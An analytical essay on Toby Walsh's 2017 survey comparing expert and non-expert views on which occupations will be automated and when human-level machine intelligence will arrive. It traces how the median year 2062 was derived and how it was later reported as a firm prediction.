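# Toby Walsh's 2017 survey of experts and non-experts on automation, and the 2062 forecast

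## Who was surveyed in 2017 and what they were asked

In January and February 2017, Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, asked 849 people which occupations machines would take over within two decades, and when machines would be able to do most jobs as well as people. The AI and robotics researchers among them expected machines to take over fewer occupations than a group of news readers did. The researchers' estimate of when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do most jobs as well as people was also more than twenty years later than the news readers' estimate. Walsh concluded from this gap, in *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018), that society may have more time to prepare for automation than the public fears. His book *2062: The World that AI Made* takes its title from the experts'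 midpoint estimate.

Technological unemployment occurs when machines take over work faster than new work appears for the people who did it. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that the technology of his day would eventually create more jobs than it destroyed. Walsh thinks Keynes was right about that period but is less sure about the coming one, because people are likely to have fewer and fewer advantages over machines. Walsh's survey covers the destruction of jobs but has no question about new occupations, and he leaves open whether total employment will grow or shrink.

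### The Oxford study behind the survey

The survey grew out of Frey and Osborne's widely reported estimate, in *The Future of Employment* (2013), that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. They started from O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. After matching it to official job statistics, they had 702 occupations to rate.

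There was no record of which of the 702 occupations machines could do, so Frey and Osborne made one for 70 of them. Drawing on a workshop at Oxford University's engineering department, they and a group of machine learning researchers read the O\*NET description of each occupation and labelled it 1 if it was automatable or 0 if it was not. They gave a 1 only if they thought state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do all of the occupation's tasks, and they labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. The 37 occupations labelled 1 included cashiers, taxi drivers, accountants and technical writers, and the 33 labelled 0 included surgeons, clergy, lawyers, plumbers and waiters.

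These labels then served to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. For each occupation it had nine O\*NET ratings, which stood for the three things Frey and Osborne thought machines would find hardest:

- perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces)
- creativity (originality, knowledge of the fine arts)
- social intelligence (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others)

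The classifier learned which ratings went with which label and gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of computerisation. Recreational therapists had the lowest, 0.0028, and telemarketers the highest, 0.99. Frey and Osborne counted occupations above 0.7 as high risk, and these accounted for 47% of US jobs.

They described the jobs as potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and did not estimate how many would actually disappear. Walsh gives the horizon more firmly, as the next two decades.

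Walsh tested the 70 hand labels and not the classifier, which did well on paper. He reports a precision of 94%, a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 94%, and applying a cutoff of 0.7 to the figures in Frey and Osborne's appendix gives the same results. The classifier puts 32 of the 70 occupations above the cutoff, and 30 of those are labelled 1 (precision). Those 30 are 81% of the 37 occupations labelled 1 (sensitivity). It puts 31 of the 33 occupations labelled 0 below the cutoff (specificity), the exceptions being waiters and a combined entry for hunters and trappers.

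But all of these figures measure agreement with the labels. If the Oxford group was wrong about accountants, a classifier that reproduces their label is wrong too, and may repeat the mistake for unlabelled jobs with similar ratings. Frey and Osborne knew this and treated their labels as noisy measurements, hoping the classifier would smooth out some of the errors. Walsh set aside the question of whether O\*NET's ratings are good enough to extrapolate from 70 occupations to 702, because there is no correct list to check the answer against. The labels were easier to test, since he could ask several hundred people about the same 70 occupations and see whether they agreed with the small group in Oxford.

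Walsh's question differed slightly from the Oxford group's. The Oxford group judged whether current equipment could do the whole job, with no date attached, while Walsh's respondents judged whether the occupation was at risk within two decades. Someone could consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

### The three groups

The survey ran from 20 January to 5 February 2017. The AI experts were 200 authors from two selective conferences, the 2015 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the 2011 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI).

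The survey included 101 robotics experts. Some were fellows of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) in its Robotics and Automation Society, and the others had published at the society's 2016 conference, ICRA. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017), the preprint of the journal paper, adds that Walsh sent questionnaires to this group until he had at least 100 replies. Neither version gives the number of invitations, so the response rate is unknown for both sets of experts.

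The non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write news and analysis for a general audience. They followed a link at the end of an article about AI and submitted 548 responses. Walsh's statistics on the 70 occupations use only 473 of these. AI Impacts, which summarized the paper in *Walsh 2017 survey*, could find no reason for the difference. The other 75 people may have left some occupations unclassified, but this is a guess.

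Nobody seems to have tested these readers' knowledge of AI. Walsh supposes, reasonably enough, that most were not experts and were unlikely to publish at conferences like AAAI or ICRA. He describes The Conversation's readers as follows:

| | Readers of The Conversation |
|---|---|
| Country | 36% Australia, 29% United States, 7% United Kingdom, 4% Canada, 24% elsewhere |
| Education | 85% have an undergraduate degree or higher |
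| Age | more than a third are 34 or under, 59% are under 44, 11% are 65 or older |
| Work | more than two thirds are employed, a quarter are in higher education or about to enter it |
| Income | 40% report $100,000 a year or more |

The table more likely describes the site's readers, from whom the 548 respondents came, than the respondents themselves. Walsh refers to the site's readers, and the country shares are the same as those for the whole readership. AI Impacts, however, reads the figures as describing the respondents.

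Walsh wrote the article himself, under the title "Know when to fold 'em: AI beats world's top poker players". CSIRO, the Australian research agency to which his Data61 group belonged, republished it on its blog. The article covered Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, which was about to beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. Walsh wrote that the match would end "later today", and according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, the last hands were played on 30 January. The non-experts therefore had roughly the last week of the survey to answer.

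Before they reached the link, readers saw a history of games in which machines had beaten people, from backgammon in 1979 to Go in 2016. They then read that AI was starting to take over in narrow fields such as reading mammograms and transcribing Chinese, and that this list "increases almost weekly". They also read that Libratus could play only two-player poker, and that Walsh expected it to be a few years before computers played well against four or more opponents.

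Walsh then asked in the article whether computers would take all the jobs, gave the 47% estimate, and noted that one of its limitations was its reliance on 70 labelled jobs. He appealed to the "wisdom of the crowd" for a better prediction and offered a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice. In the paragraph after the invitation, he told readers that taxi drivers, truck drivers, radiographers and now poker professionals were clearly under threat, whatever the survey found. Taxi drivers and light truck drivers were among the 70 occupations respondents had to classify.

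### The eight questions

The first seven questions each listed ten occupations, and respondents marked each occupation as either at risk of automation in the next two decades or not. Respondents who thought the chances were about even still had to choose one or the other. A link beside each occupation led to a description of the work and the skills it required.

Walsh put the easiest sets first. Question 1 had the five occupations that Frey and Osborne's classifier rated most at risk and the five it rated least at risk, question 2 had the next five from each end, and later questions continued towards the middle of the ranking. The ten occupations in each question appeared in random order. He hoped that an easy start would keep people from giving up early and prepare them for the harder judgements. His paper does not print the sets, so the table below reconstructs them by applying his rule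 to the ranking in Frey and Osborne's appendix. An asterisk marks a hand label that disagrees with its column, meaning a 1 on the left or a 0 on the right.

| Question | Lower-rated five | Higher-rated five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | physicians and surgeons, dentists, social service managers, preschool teachers, clergy | insurance underwriters, data entry keyers, loan officers, credit analysts, claims adjusters |
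| 2 | registered nurses, family therapists, chief executives, preschool administrators, civil engineers | credit authorisers, file clerks, cashiers, farm labour contractors, casino dealers |
| 3 | fashion designers, addiction counsellors, lawyers, event planners, landscape architects | switchboard operators, electrical assemblers, paralegals, couriers, waiters\* |
| 4 | other healthcare practitioners, compliance officers, childcare workers, head cooks, electrical engineers | accountants, forklift and tractor operators, tax examiners, human resources assistants, taxi drivers |
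| 5 | physicists, hairdressers, concierges, athletes, zoologists | sewing machine operators, technical writers, medical transcriptionists, parking attendants, machine tool operators |
| 6 | plumbers, flight attendants, surveyors\*, judges, judicial law clerks\* | meter readers, sheet metal workers, electrical drafters, fast food cooks, hunters and trappers\* |
| 7 | economists, cost estimators\*, transport managers, market research analysts\*, motorboat operators\* | dishwashers, civil engineering technicians, maids\*, light truck drivers, bus drivers |

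In the first question, the classifier's probabilities are all either below 0.01 or at least 0.98. In the seventh, they range only from 0.43 for economists to 0.77 for dishwashers, and four of the ten hand labels disagree with the classifier's probabilities.

The eighth question asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Walsh defined as the point at which a computer can do "most human professions" at least as well as "a typical human". He wanted to see whether people who expected HLMI later would also name fewer occupations at risk. Respondents estimated when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI had arrived, choosing each answer from eight options: 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100, and never.

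Someone might answer 2030, 2050 and after 2100, meaning that HLMI has a small chance of arriving by 2030, an even chance by 2050, and a less than 90% chance by 2100. A person who answers "never" for the 90% date may well still expect HLMI, but thinks the chance will never reach 90%.

The definition and the three probabilities come from an earlier survey, described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Respondents to that survey could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, or never. Walsh's respondents could not choose 2062 because his options jumped from 2050 to 2075, and he estimated the medians by interpolation.

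### What would count as HLMI

Müller and Bostrom wanted a definition based on what a machine can do, without loaded terms such as "human-level" and "artificial general intelligence". Their definition is less precise than it sounds when applied to particular machines.

A system that can do nearly every office job but has no body might or might not count as HLMI, depending on whether one counts professions or workers. If one counts professions, the answer also depends on how finely the list divides them. Frey and Osborne's list of 702 occupations includes about a hundred kinds of production work, from baking to tyre building, and about as many in construction, mining and repair. The system could not do these jobs or those of drivers, nurses and cleaners, and it would need to do 352 of the occupations to reach a majority. If one counts workers, the answer might depend on the country, because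 the system could qualify where most people work in offices but not where most people farm.

A machine that can do only a few dozen very common jobs, such as cashier, salesperson and driver, could do the work of a large share of all workers and still fail at most of the professions on the list, where cashiers and watch repairers each count once. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that it might have been better to specify whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. Walsh kept their wording, which made his results easier to compare with theirs but preserved the ambiguity.

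"Typical human" is also ambiguous. Read literally, the definition covers a robot that performs surgery better than the average adult but worse than the average surgeon, since the average adult cannot perform surgery at all. Most respondents presumably had a typical member of the profession in mind, which is a much higher standard, but the wording does not specify this. One expert in the earlier survey wrote back that they could not say what a typical human is, and answered only after some persuasion.

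The definition also does not specify whether one machine must do all these jobs or a thousand specialised programs would count collectively. It does not mention cost either, so a machine too expensive for any employer to use could qualify.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of machine learning researchers, uses the same abbreviation, HLMI, for something much more demanding. It defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". The office machine might meet Walsh's definition, but it doesn't meet this one because it can't do manual tasks.

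## Which occupations each group expected to be automated

Both groups of experts marked fewer of the 70 occupations as at risk within two decades than the non-experts did. Walsh reports these figures, to which the table adds each mean as a share of the 70:

| Group | Respondents | Mean | Share of the 70 | Median | Standard deviation | 95% confidence interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
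| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 41% | 29 | 10.1 | 27.0 to 31.0 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 44% | 33 | 10.8 | 29.6 to 32.6 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 52% | 37 | 10.9 | 35.6 to 37.5 |

Frey and Osborne's group had labelled 37 of the 70 occupations as automatable, or 53%. The experts were more cautious, while the non-experts' median was also 37. The non-experts may still have chosen different occupations, since two lists of 37 drawn from the same 70 could have as few as four in common.

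The 75 non-experts missing from Walsh's table probably make little difference. Even if they had all answered like the average expert, the non-experts' mean would fall only to 35.7. The table also misstates the lower confidence bound for the AI experts as 29.9, while Walsh's text gives 29.6. The standard error is 10.8 divided by the square root of 200, or about 0.76, and a 95% interval extends roughly twice that distance on either side of the mean. This gives 29.6, the figure used above. Walsh's preprint has the same mismatch.

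Walsh compared the means with t-tests, which estimate how often a gap at least as large would occur by chance if the groups really had the same mean. For the non-experts and either group of experts, that would be less than once in 10,000 samples. For the two expert groups, it would be about once in ten (p = 0.096), which is too often to reject the idea that they have the same mean. This doesn't prove that they agree, because the data are also compatible with AI experts marking, on average, anywhere from 0.4 fewer to 4.6 more occupations than robotics experts.

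The differences between the groups were so statistically significant partly because the samples were large. The non-experts' mean is about 0.5 standard deviations above that of the AI experts and 0.7 above that of the robotics experts, so the groups overlap considerably. If the counts roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen non-expert would mark more occupations than a randomly chosen AI expert about 64% of the time, and more than a randomly chosen robotics expert about 69% of the time. About three in ten non-experts would mark fewer than the average AI expert.

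### The largest disagreements

The journal version of the paper adds a comparison of individual occupations, with the two expert groups combined. Walsh gives percentages for the four with the widest gaps:

| Occupation | Experts who marked it at risk | Non-experts who marked it at risk | Oxford label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 12% | 39% | not automatable |
| Electrical engineer | 6% | 33% | not automatable |
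| Technical writer | 31% | 54% | automatable |
| Civil engineer | 6% | 30% | not automatable |

The next largest gaps, of around 20 percentage points, were for law clerks, market research analysts and marketing specialists, lawyers, and physicians and surgeons, all of which usually require a degree.

But these eight occupations account for less than a third of the overall difference. A group's mean count is the sum of the shares of its members who marked each occupation. The experts together averaged 30.4 occupations, 6.1 fewer than the non-experts. The four occupations in the table contribute about 1.0 of that difference and the next four about 0.8. The remaining 62 contribute about 4.3, or seven percentage points each on average, so most of the difference comes from non-experts being a little more inclined to say yes across the whole list.

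Walsh agreed with the experts on all four occupations. He doubted that economists were at much risk, even if machines took over parts of their work, and he questioned the 43% risk that Frey and Osborne's classifier gave them. After going through the tasks O\*NET lists for electrical engineers, he thought machines were unlikely to design electrical instruments or coordinate manufacturing soon, and that only a few parts of the job, such as technical drawing, would be automated within two decades. He judged civil engineers the same way.

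Walsh disagreed with both the Oxford label for technical writers and the classifier, which put their risk of automation at 89%. He argued that programs could already write short news reports but were still far from being able to write long, detailed technical documents. He also cited official US projections of job growth over the following decade for all four occupations.

### The four occupations since the survey

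The two decades end in 2037, so nearly half of the period has passed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its newest figures in *Employment Projections* in August 2026. The table below compares the growth rates Walsh cited with recent ones from the bureau's profiles of economists, electrical engineers, technical writers and civil engineers. The figures for civil engineers are a year older than the others.

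The last column shows a measure of AI use from *Working with AI*, by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025). They matched conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to the work activities in O\*NET. An occupation scores higher if people bring more of its activities to Copilot, if Copilot completes them more often, and if it can handle more of each activity. Each score below is the average for the occupation's broader group.

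| Occupation | Jobs | Ten-year growth Walsh cited | Recent ten-year projection | AI applicability of its group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 18,600 | 5–9% | 5% | 0.26 (social scientists) |
| Electrical engineer | 199,700 | 5–9% | 10% | 0.22 (engineers) |
| Technical writer | 46,400 | 10–14% | 1% | 0.38 (media and communication workers) |
| Civil engineer | 368,900 | 10–14% | 5% | 0.22 (engineers) |

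The bureau expects 3% growth for all occupations together. It expects faster growth for economists and both kinds of engineer, and these figures are no evidence that the experts were wrong about them.

Technical writers are the doubtful case. Walsh's argument about long documents no longer holds, because language models now write them routinely. In the first paper of its Economic Index (2025), Anthropic found that people used its Claude models mainly for software development and technical writing. Media and communication workers have the highest applicability score of more than ninety groups, based on conversations from 2024, before large improvements in the models.

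The bureau has also lowered its growth projection for technical writers, from 4% for 2023–33 to 1% for 2025–35, and it warns that AI tools may slow hiring by making each writer more productive. The number of jobs in its figures fell from 56,400 in 2024 (according to O\*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*) to 46,400 in 2025. AI may have caused some of this fall, but so may changes in how the bureau estimates employment, and one year's change is weak evidence.

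These projections support the experts less than they appear to. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the bureau explains that it assumes technology will progress at its historical pace and adjusts for AI only where there is convincing evidence. It doesn't intend the results as a forecast. Walsh used projections of this kind to help settle a disagreement about automation, but a method that assumes ordinary technological progress can't show whether progress will be unusually fast.

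### What "at risk" can mean

A respondent who answered yes to Walsh's question about risk within two decades could have meant that a machine would be able to do the work, that employers would use the machine, or that people would lose their jobs. Whether the non-experts were wrong about technical writers depends on which of these they meant.

Frey and Osborne's labels concerned only the first of these, but many readers took the study to be about job losses. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, wrote in *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* that the study had predicted 47% of US jobs "could be lost". Walsh explicitly left the link between jobs at risk and unemployment to future work. But when respondents marked an occupation as at risk, he described them as predicting that it was "likely to be automated", which is a stronger claim. Someone who gives an occupation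 a 20% chance of being automated might well call it at risk without thinking its automation likely.

AI may be able to do a task without people using it for that task or losing their jobs. In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic compared the tasks that language models could in theory speed up with those for which people use Claude at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, the models could speed up 94% of tasks, but use of Claude covered only 33%. Legal constraints, software requirements and the need for a person to check the output can delay adoption. For example, a model could help to authorise drug refills, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing so.

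AI use doesn't translate directly into unemployment. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the most exposed occupations. It did find that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in those occupations, though this result was barely statistically significant. Tomlinson and colleagues cite the older example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. The machines also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers.

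The bureau now publishes its own AI exposure categories alongside its projections. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that three of the five data sources behind the categories estimate what AI could do, and the other two record what people use it for. The categories rank occupations by exposure but don't identify which jobs will disappear.

### Occupations as bundles of tasks

Even with an agreed meaning of "at risk", a yes-or-no answer about a whole occupation misses differences between the jobs within it. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn argued in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different tasks. Using a survey in which workers described what they did, they estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk, compared with Frey and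 Osborne's estimate of 47%.

Suppose a job consists of ten equally time-consuming tasks and a machine can do seven of them. Frey and Osborne's rule required a machine to do every task, so they would label the job 0, meaning not automatable. Walsh gave his respondents no such rule. Two people who agreed about what the machine could do might still answer differently, one saying no because three tasks remain and the other saying yes because most of the work is gone. This could explain some of the gap between experts and non-experts. Walsh argued that only a few of the engineers' tasks would be automated, but a non-expert who accepted that might still have marked engineers as at risk.

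The objection is often used to argue that forecasts of automation are too high, but an answer of "no" can also mislead. If a machine does 70% of the work and demand stays the same, an employer may need far fewer people, even though the occupation survives. On the other hand, the remaining tasks may limit how much work gets done. Anthropic's report cites work by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb on jobs whose tasks depend closely on one another. Employment in such jobs might not change until AI has reached all of the tasks to some degree.

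Current measures of exposure avoid the yes-or-no problem by scoring tasks or activities separately, but they also need careful reading. In Tomlinson and colleagues' data, religious workers score 0.26, the same as social scientists, although Frey and Osborne's classifier placed clergy among the five least automatable of the 70 occupations. A chatbot can help write a sermon without replacing the person who gives it. Dishwashers, whom the Oxford group labelled automatable, have no measurable exposure in Anthropic's data because a language model can't wash dishes, although a robot might be able to.

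### Whether later HLMI dates explain the experts' caution

Walsh attributes the gap to the experts expecting HLMI to arrive decades later than the non-experts do. As evidence, he plots the average number of occupations respondents marked as at risk against the year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving. Respondents who chose later years tended to mark fewer occupations. This pattern fits his explanation, but it could have other causes.

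The graph has a single line, apparently for all respondents. Non-experts gave earlier dates and marked more occupations, so combining the groups could produce a downward slope even if the two answers were unrelated within each group. For example, if non-experts made up 80% of the people who answered 2030 and 40% of those who answered 2100, the group averages above would make the mean count fall from 35.3 to 32.8 solely because the mix of people had changed.

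A respondent's general attitude to technology could also shape both answers. Someone impressed by recent progress may mark more occupations and choose an earlier date without basing either answer on the other.

Respondents' answers about occupations could even have influenced their dates for HLMI, rather than the other way around, because they classified all 70 occupations before giving a date. A person who had just marked 50 occupations as at risk within two decades might choose an early date to be consistent.

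The two questions also overlap in content. HLMI requires a machine that can do most professions, and a person who marks more than 35 of the 70 occupations is saying that most of the list is at risk by 2037. The average non-expert marked more than 35, unlike the average expert. The list isn't a representative sample of professions, but some correlation between answers to the two questions is almost guaranteed. That correlation is good evidence that people answered coherently, but much weaker evidence about why the experts were cautious.

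A better test would compare experts and non-experts who gave the same HLMI date, but Walsh did not publish this comparison. If experts and non-experts who answered 2050 typically marked about the same number of occupations, Walsh's explanation would be more plausible, although a single attitude could still have influenced both the date a person gave and the number of occupations they marked. If the experts still marked five or six fewer, something other than the date would have to explain most of the gap.

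## Where the year 2062 comes from and what it means

The year 2062 is not among the dates in Walsh's paper. It comes from the survey's last question, on when HLMI would arrive, for which Walsh published each group's median answers:

| Chance that HLMI has arrived | AI experts | Robotics experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

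Robotics experts gave a slightly earlier year than AI experts for a 10% chance of HLMI, but later years for a 50% and a 90% chance, so neither group was consistently more cautious. Non-experts gave earlier years than both groups at every probability. The gap was seven to nine years at 10%, 22 to 26 years at 50%, and 49 to 58 years at 90%. The typical non-expert gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2060, about the same year by which the typical AI expert gave it a 50% chance (2061).

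### What a median 50% year means

About half of the AI experts gave a 50% year later than 2061. Those who gave an earlier year, such as 2050, thought HLMI was as likely to come after that year, or never, as before it. The median therefore doesn't mean that most experts expected HLMI by 2061 or considered 2061 the most likely year.

It also differs from the year in which the experts' average probability reaches 50%. Suppose three experts give HLMI a 5%, 50% and 60% chance of arriving by 2061. The second expert reaches 50% in 2061, the third earlier and the first later, so the median year is 2061. But the average probability they give for arrival by 2061 is 38%.

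The median also moves no further for an expert who answered "never" than for one who answered 2100. This keeps a few extreme answers from dominating the result, but it hides them. In *How will artificial intelligence shape our future?* (2020), a podcast from BETA, the Australian Government's behavioural economics team, Walsh said that the experts' answers varied hugely, that 8% of them had answered "never", and that the other 92% expected machines as smart as humans in the next 50 or 100 years. The survey can't establish the last claim, since an expert who chose "after 2100" could have been thinking of 2110 or 2500.

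### Interpolating between 2050 and 2075

To get a median of 2061 from options that jumped from 2050 to 2075, Walsh drew a straight line between the shares of respondents at those two options and read off where it crossed 50%. The shares below are invented to show how this works, except for the 8% who answered "never":

| Answer for the 50% year | Share of experts | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 or earlier | 40% | 40% |
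| 2075 | 22% | 62% |
| 2100 | 14% | 76% |
| After 2100 | 16% | 92% |
| Never | 8% | 100% |

The running total is 40% at 2050 and 62% at 2075, so the median falls between those years. The total reaches 50% after 10 of the 22 percentage points of increase. If it rises in a straight line, the median is 2050 + 25 × (10/22), or about 2061.

In this example the middle expert ticked 2075. The middle expert in each group in Walsh's real data must have done so too, because an interpolated median of 2061 or 2065 is possible only if fewer than half of the group chose 2050 or earlier and at least half chose 2075 or earlier. Without interpolation, the median for both groups of experts would be 2075.

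Interpolation is reasonable if people who ticked 2075 meant "by 2075" and their real dates were spread evenly between 2050 and 2075. But some people may have picked the option closest to their real date. An expert thinking of 2058 would then have ticked 2050, and one thinking of 2080 would have ticked 2075. If everyone did this, the 40% in the example would cover all dates up to mid-2062, halfway between the options, and the 62% would cover all dates up to 2087. The same answers would then give a median of about 2074. Walsh's paper doesn't show whether the questionnaire told people which way to round.

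How Walsh treated answers of "never" also affects the median, though less. His graphs put "never" at the far end of the axis, which suggests that he kept these respondents in the total. If he had left them out, the invented shares would give a median of about 2057.

The experts' 90% years are even less reliable. Both lie beyond 2100, where the only remaining options were "after 2100" and "never", and interpolating along a straight line requires a year at each end. Walsh must have assigned some end date to "after 2100", but he doesn't give it. If, for example, 45% of experts chose 2100 or earlier and another 35% chose "after 2100", the median would be about 2104 with an end date of 2125 and about 2114 with an end date of 2200. The exact years 2109 and 2118 therefore carry little information. The answers do show that more than half of each expert group put their 90% year after 2100 or answered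 "never".

### From 2061 and 2065 to 2062

Walsh's paper has no median for all 301 experts together, but 2062 fits the figures it does have. Weighting each group's 50% year by its size gives

(200 × 2061 + 101 × 2065) / 301 ≈ 2062.3.

The average of two groups' medians generally differs from the median of the combined group. Here the average equals the combined median only if the groups' curves are equally steep between 2050 and 2075, that is, if the same share of each group ticked 2075. But the difference can't be large. If the AI experts' curve were twice as steep as the robotics experts' curve, the combined median would be 2061.8, and if the robotics experts' curve were twice as steep, it would be 2063.0.

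The book supports this reconstruction. Mal Warwick on Books, a review site, quotes a passage in which Walsh gives 2112 as the experts' median for a 90% probability. The paper has no such figure, but weighting 2109 and 2118 by group size gives 2112.0. (The review also has Walsh polling 500 AI professionals, which is wrong, since only the non-experts numbered more than 500.)

The last digit of 2062 still isn't meaningful. Chance variation in which experts replied could easily move the running total by five or six percentage points, which would shift the median by about six years in either direction on the invented curve above. Not knowing exactly how people rounded adds to this uncertainty.

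Walsh also had a personal reason for choosing 2062 as his title. He told Michael Brooks, in an interview for Baku magazine, that it was the median of the dates 300 colleagues had given him, but that he settled on it when he realised that in 2062 his daughter would be the age he was at the time. He called the book more about her future than his own. DW's *Artificial intelligence* (2019), an interview with the German broadcaster, gives only the daughter's age as the reason for the year and does not mention the survey.

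### How an even chance became a prediction

The experts had given an even chance of a computer that could do most professions. Walsh described this more loosely when he talked about the book. He told Brooks that he had asked when machines would be "as smart as humans", and in Cosmos' *when machines exceed humans* he described the date as the median answer for when machines would match humans "in all of their abilities". That is a much more demanding standard, because a computer that could do 60% of professions would meet the survey's definition while lacking the abilities that the other 40% need, as well as any that people use only outside work.

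Publicity for Walsh's book *2062* also left out the even chance. Leigh Bureau, his speaking agency, says on its *2062* page that a majority of experts predict we are "likely" to have built machines as intelligent as us by 2062. This is fairly close, but the survey supports only about half of the experts and an even chance, which is not quite "likely". The publisher's description on Apple Books drops "likely" and says the leading experts predict that by 2062 "we will have built machines as intelligent as us". The economist Erik Brynjolfsson went further in an endorsement on the same page, writing that machines will one day surpass humans in all forms of general intelligence and that, according to a survey of experts, this will happen in 2062.

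Walsh's university, UNSW, promoted the book in August 2018 with *Humanity confronts a defining question* (2018), which said that, according to the experts, the feat "will be achieved in the year 2062". After Walsh spoke at Sydney's Festival of Dangerous Ideas that November, UNSW attributed the date to him instead of the experts. It ran the headline "AI will match human intelligence by 2062 claims UNSW expert" and wrote that Walsh "considers 2062 the year" in which this will happen. The news agency IANS repeated the claim in Business Standard's *AI will match human intelligence by 2062*, which opens by saying that AI will match humans on "adaptability, creativity and emotional intelligence", none of which Walsh's survey had a question about.

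By then, 2062 was being presented as one professor's unqualified prediction, and about something different from what the survey had asked. It was originally the median of the years at which 301 people put the odds at 50%. Most of what UNSW reported from the talk was about present concerns: the misuse of personal data, autonomous weapons, and who is responsible when a machine kills someone.

Walsh did not always resist this. On the BETA podcast he said that he hadn't chosen the year and that 300 of his colleagues had, although none of them could have chosen it either.

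### What in the book depends on the date

Most of the book doesn't depend on HLMI arriving in 2062, or at all. In passages quoted by Mal Warwick on Books, Walsh presents it as a warning about dangers that are mostly possible with "the stupid AI we have today". His examples include unreliable military drones, the loss of privacy, police software that reproduces past discrimination, and wealth concentrating in a few technology companies. In the same passage he expects smart AI "in fifty or 100 years' time", which from 2018 would be 2068 to 2118, later than the date in the title.

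Walsh also gives ten reasons why HLMI would not inevitably lead to a technological singularity, in which machines rapidly improve themselves far beyond human intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted one for 2045. Walsh considers it very unlikely that robots will wipe out humanity, and he doubts that people will be able to upload their minds to computers.

Walsh writes in the book that we have "no real idea about the number of jobs at risk", and that some low-paid work may survive because automating it wouldn't be worth the cost. Neither point depends on when machines could do most professions.

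The date matters more for how long people have to prepare. Walsh said on the podcast that children then starting kindergarten would be working in the second half of the century, many of them in a dozen or more jobs, and need to keep learning new skills. These children would be in their late forties if HLMI arrived in 2062, and would have spent most of their careers adapting to gradual change. At the non-experts' median of 2039, they would be in their mid-twenties and just starting their careers.

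Walsh insists that the future isn't fixed and depends on what people decide now, including which decisions they leave to machines. This argument would work equally well with 2042 or 2082, although an earlier date would leave less time for those decisions. He told his university that he was pessimistic about the short term but optimistic about the long term, when machines might free people for family and art.

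### Walsh's later dates

Walsh has since suggested 2042. In the Big Issue article *Will AI be the end of humanity?*, he recalled that he had predicted in his book *2062* that AI would exceed human intelligence in about 40 years. Given recent progress, he wrote, "I might update the title today to 2042." He wrote the article, apparently in early 2026, to accompany his 2025 book *The Shortest History of AI*.

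This statement is looser than the original, because Walsh wrote "might" and based the new year on his impression of recent progress, not on another survey. He also described the old forecast as his own and as a prediction of machines that exceed human intelligence, adopting the version in the headlines. Still, the new date is 20 years earlier and only three years after the median of the non-experts, whose expectations he had wanted to dampen in 2018.

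He had been moving in this direction for some time. In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, an opinion piece for China Daily, Walsh (2025) wrote that many people's timelines were "rapidly shrinking" and that what surprised him most about AI was the speed and scale of change. He thought it reasonable to suppose that AI would match human intelligence, and likely exceed it, within our children's lifetime, and said we should entertain the idea that it might happen within our own. He didn't mention 2062, but he had picked that year partly because his daughter would be middle-aged by then, so this broad forecast is compatible with both 2042 and 2062.

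Walsh's book *God AI* came out in September 2026. According to a review in The Point, Walsh gives several reasons why human-level and superhuman AI might be out of reach, but he still expects AI smarter than humans, probably within this lifetime.

In the same month, Walsh rejected the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that is as intelligent as humans, had already arrived. OpenAI had just introduced GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to feel that we were now in the AGI era. Walsh told Information Age that he would be "amazed" if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he expected people to find trivial things an eight-year-old could do but Astra couldn't (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). Brockman had pointed to Astra's high score on the reasoning test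 ARC-AGI-3. Walsh replied that this test measures only one part of intelligence, how well a system adapts to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

Walsh was judging Astra by whether it matched *all* human cognitive capabilities, which is close to how he had retold the survey question in Cosmos. The 2062 forecast rests on a different standard. Under the 2017 definition, a system that failed at things any eight-year-old can do would still count as HLMI if it could do most professions. His doubts about Astra therefore don't show how near he thinks machines are to what the 301 experts were asked about.

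## Do the experts' later dates show that society has more time?

To get from his survey to the conclusion that technical barriers may give society more time, Walsh needs four claims:

1. The people he surveyed hold roughly the views of AI experts and of the public.
2. Experts judge the arrival of HLMI better than the public does.
3. The technical barriers that make experts cautious will last for decades.
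4. If HLMI arrives later, society has more time to adapt.

He defends his choice of experts in some detail but mostly takes the other claims for granted.

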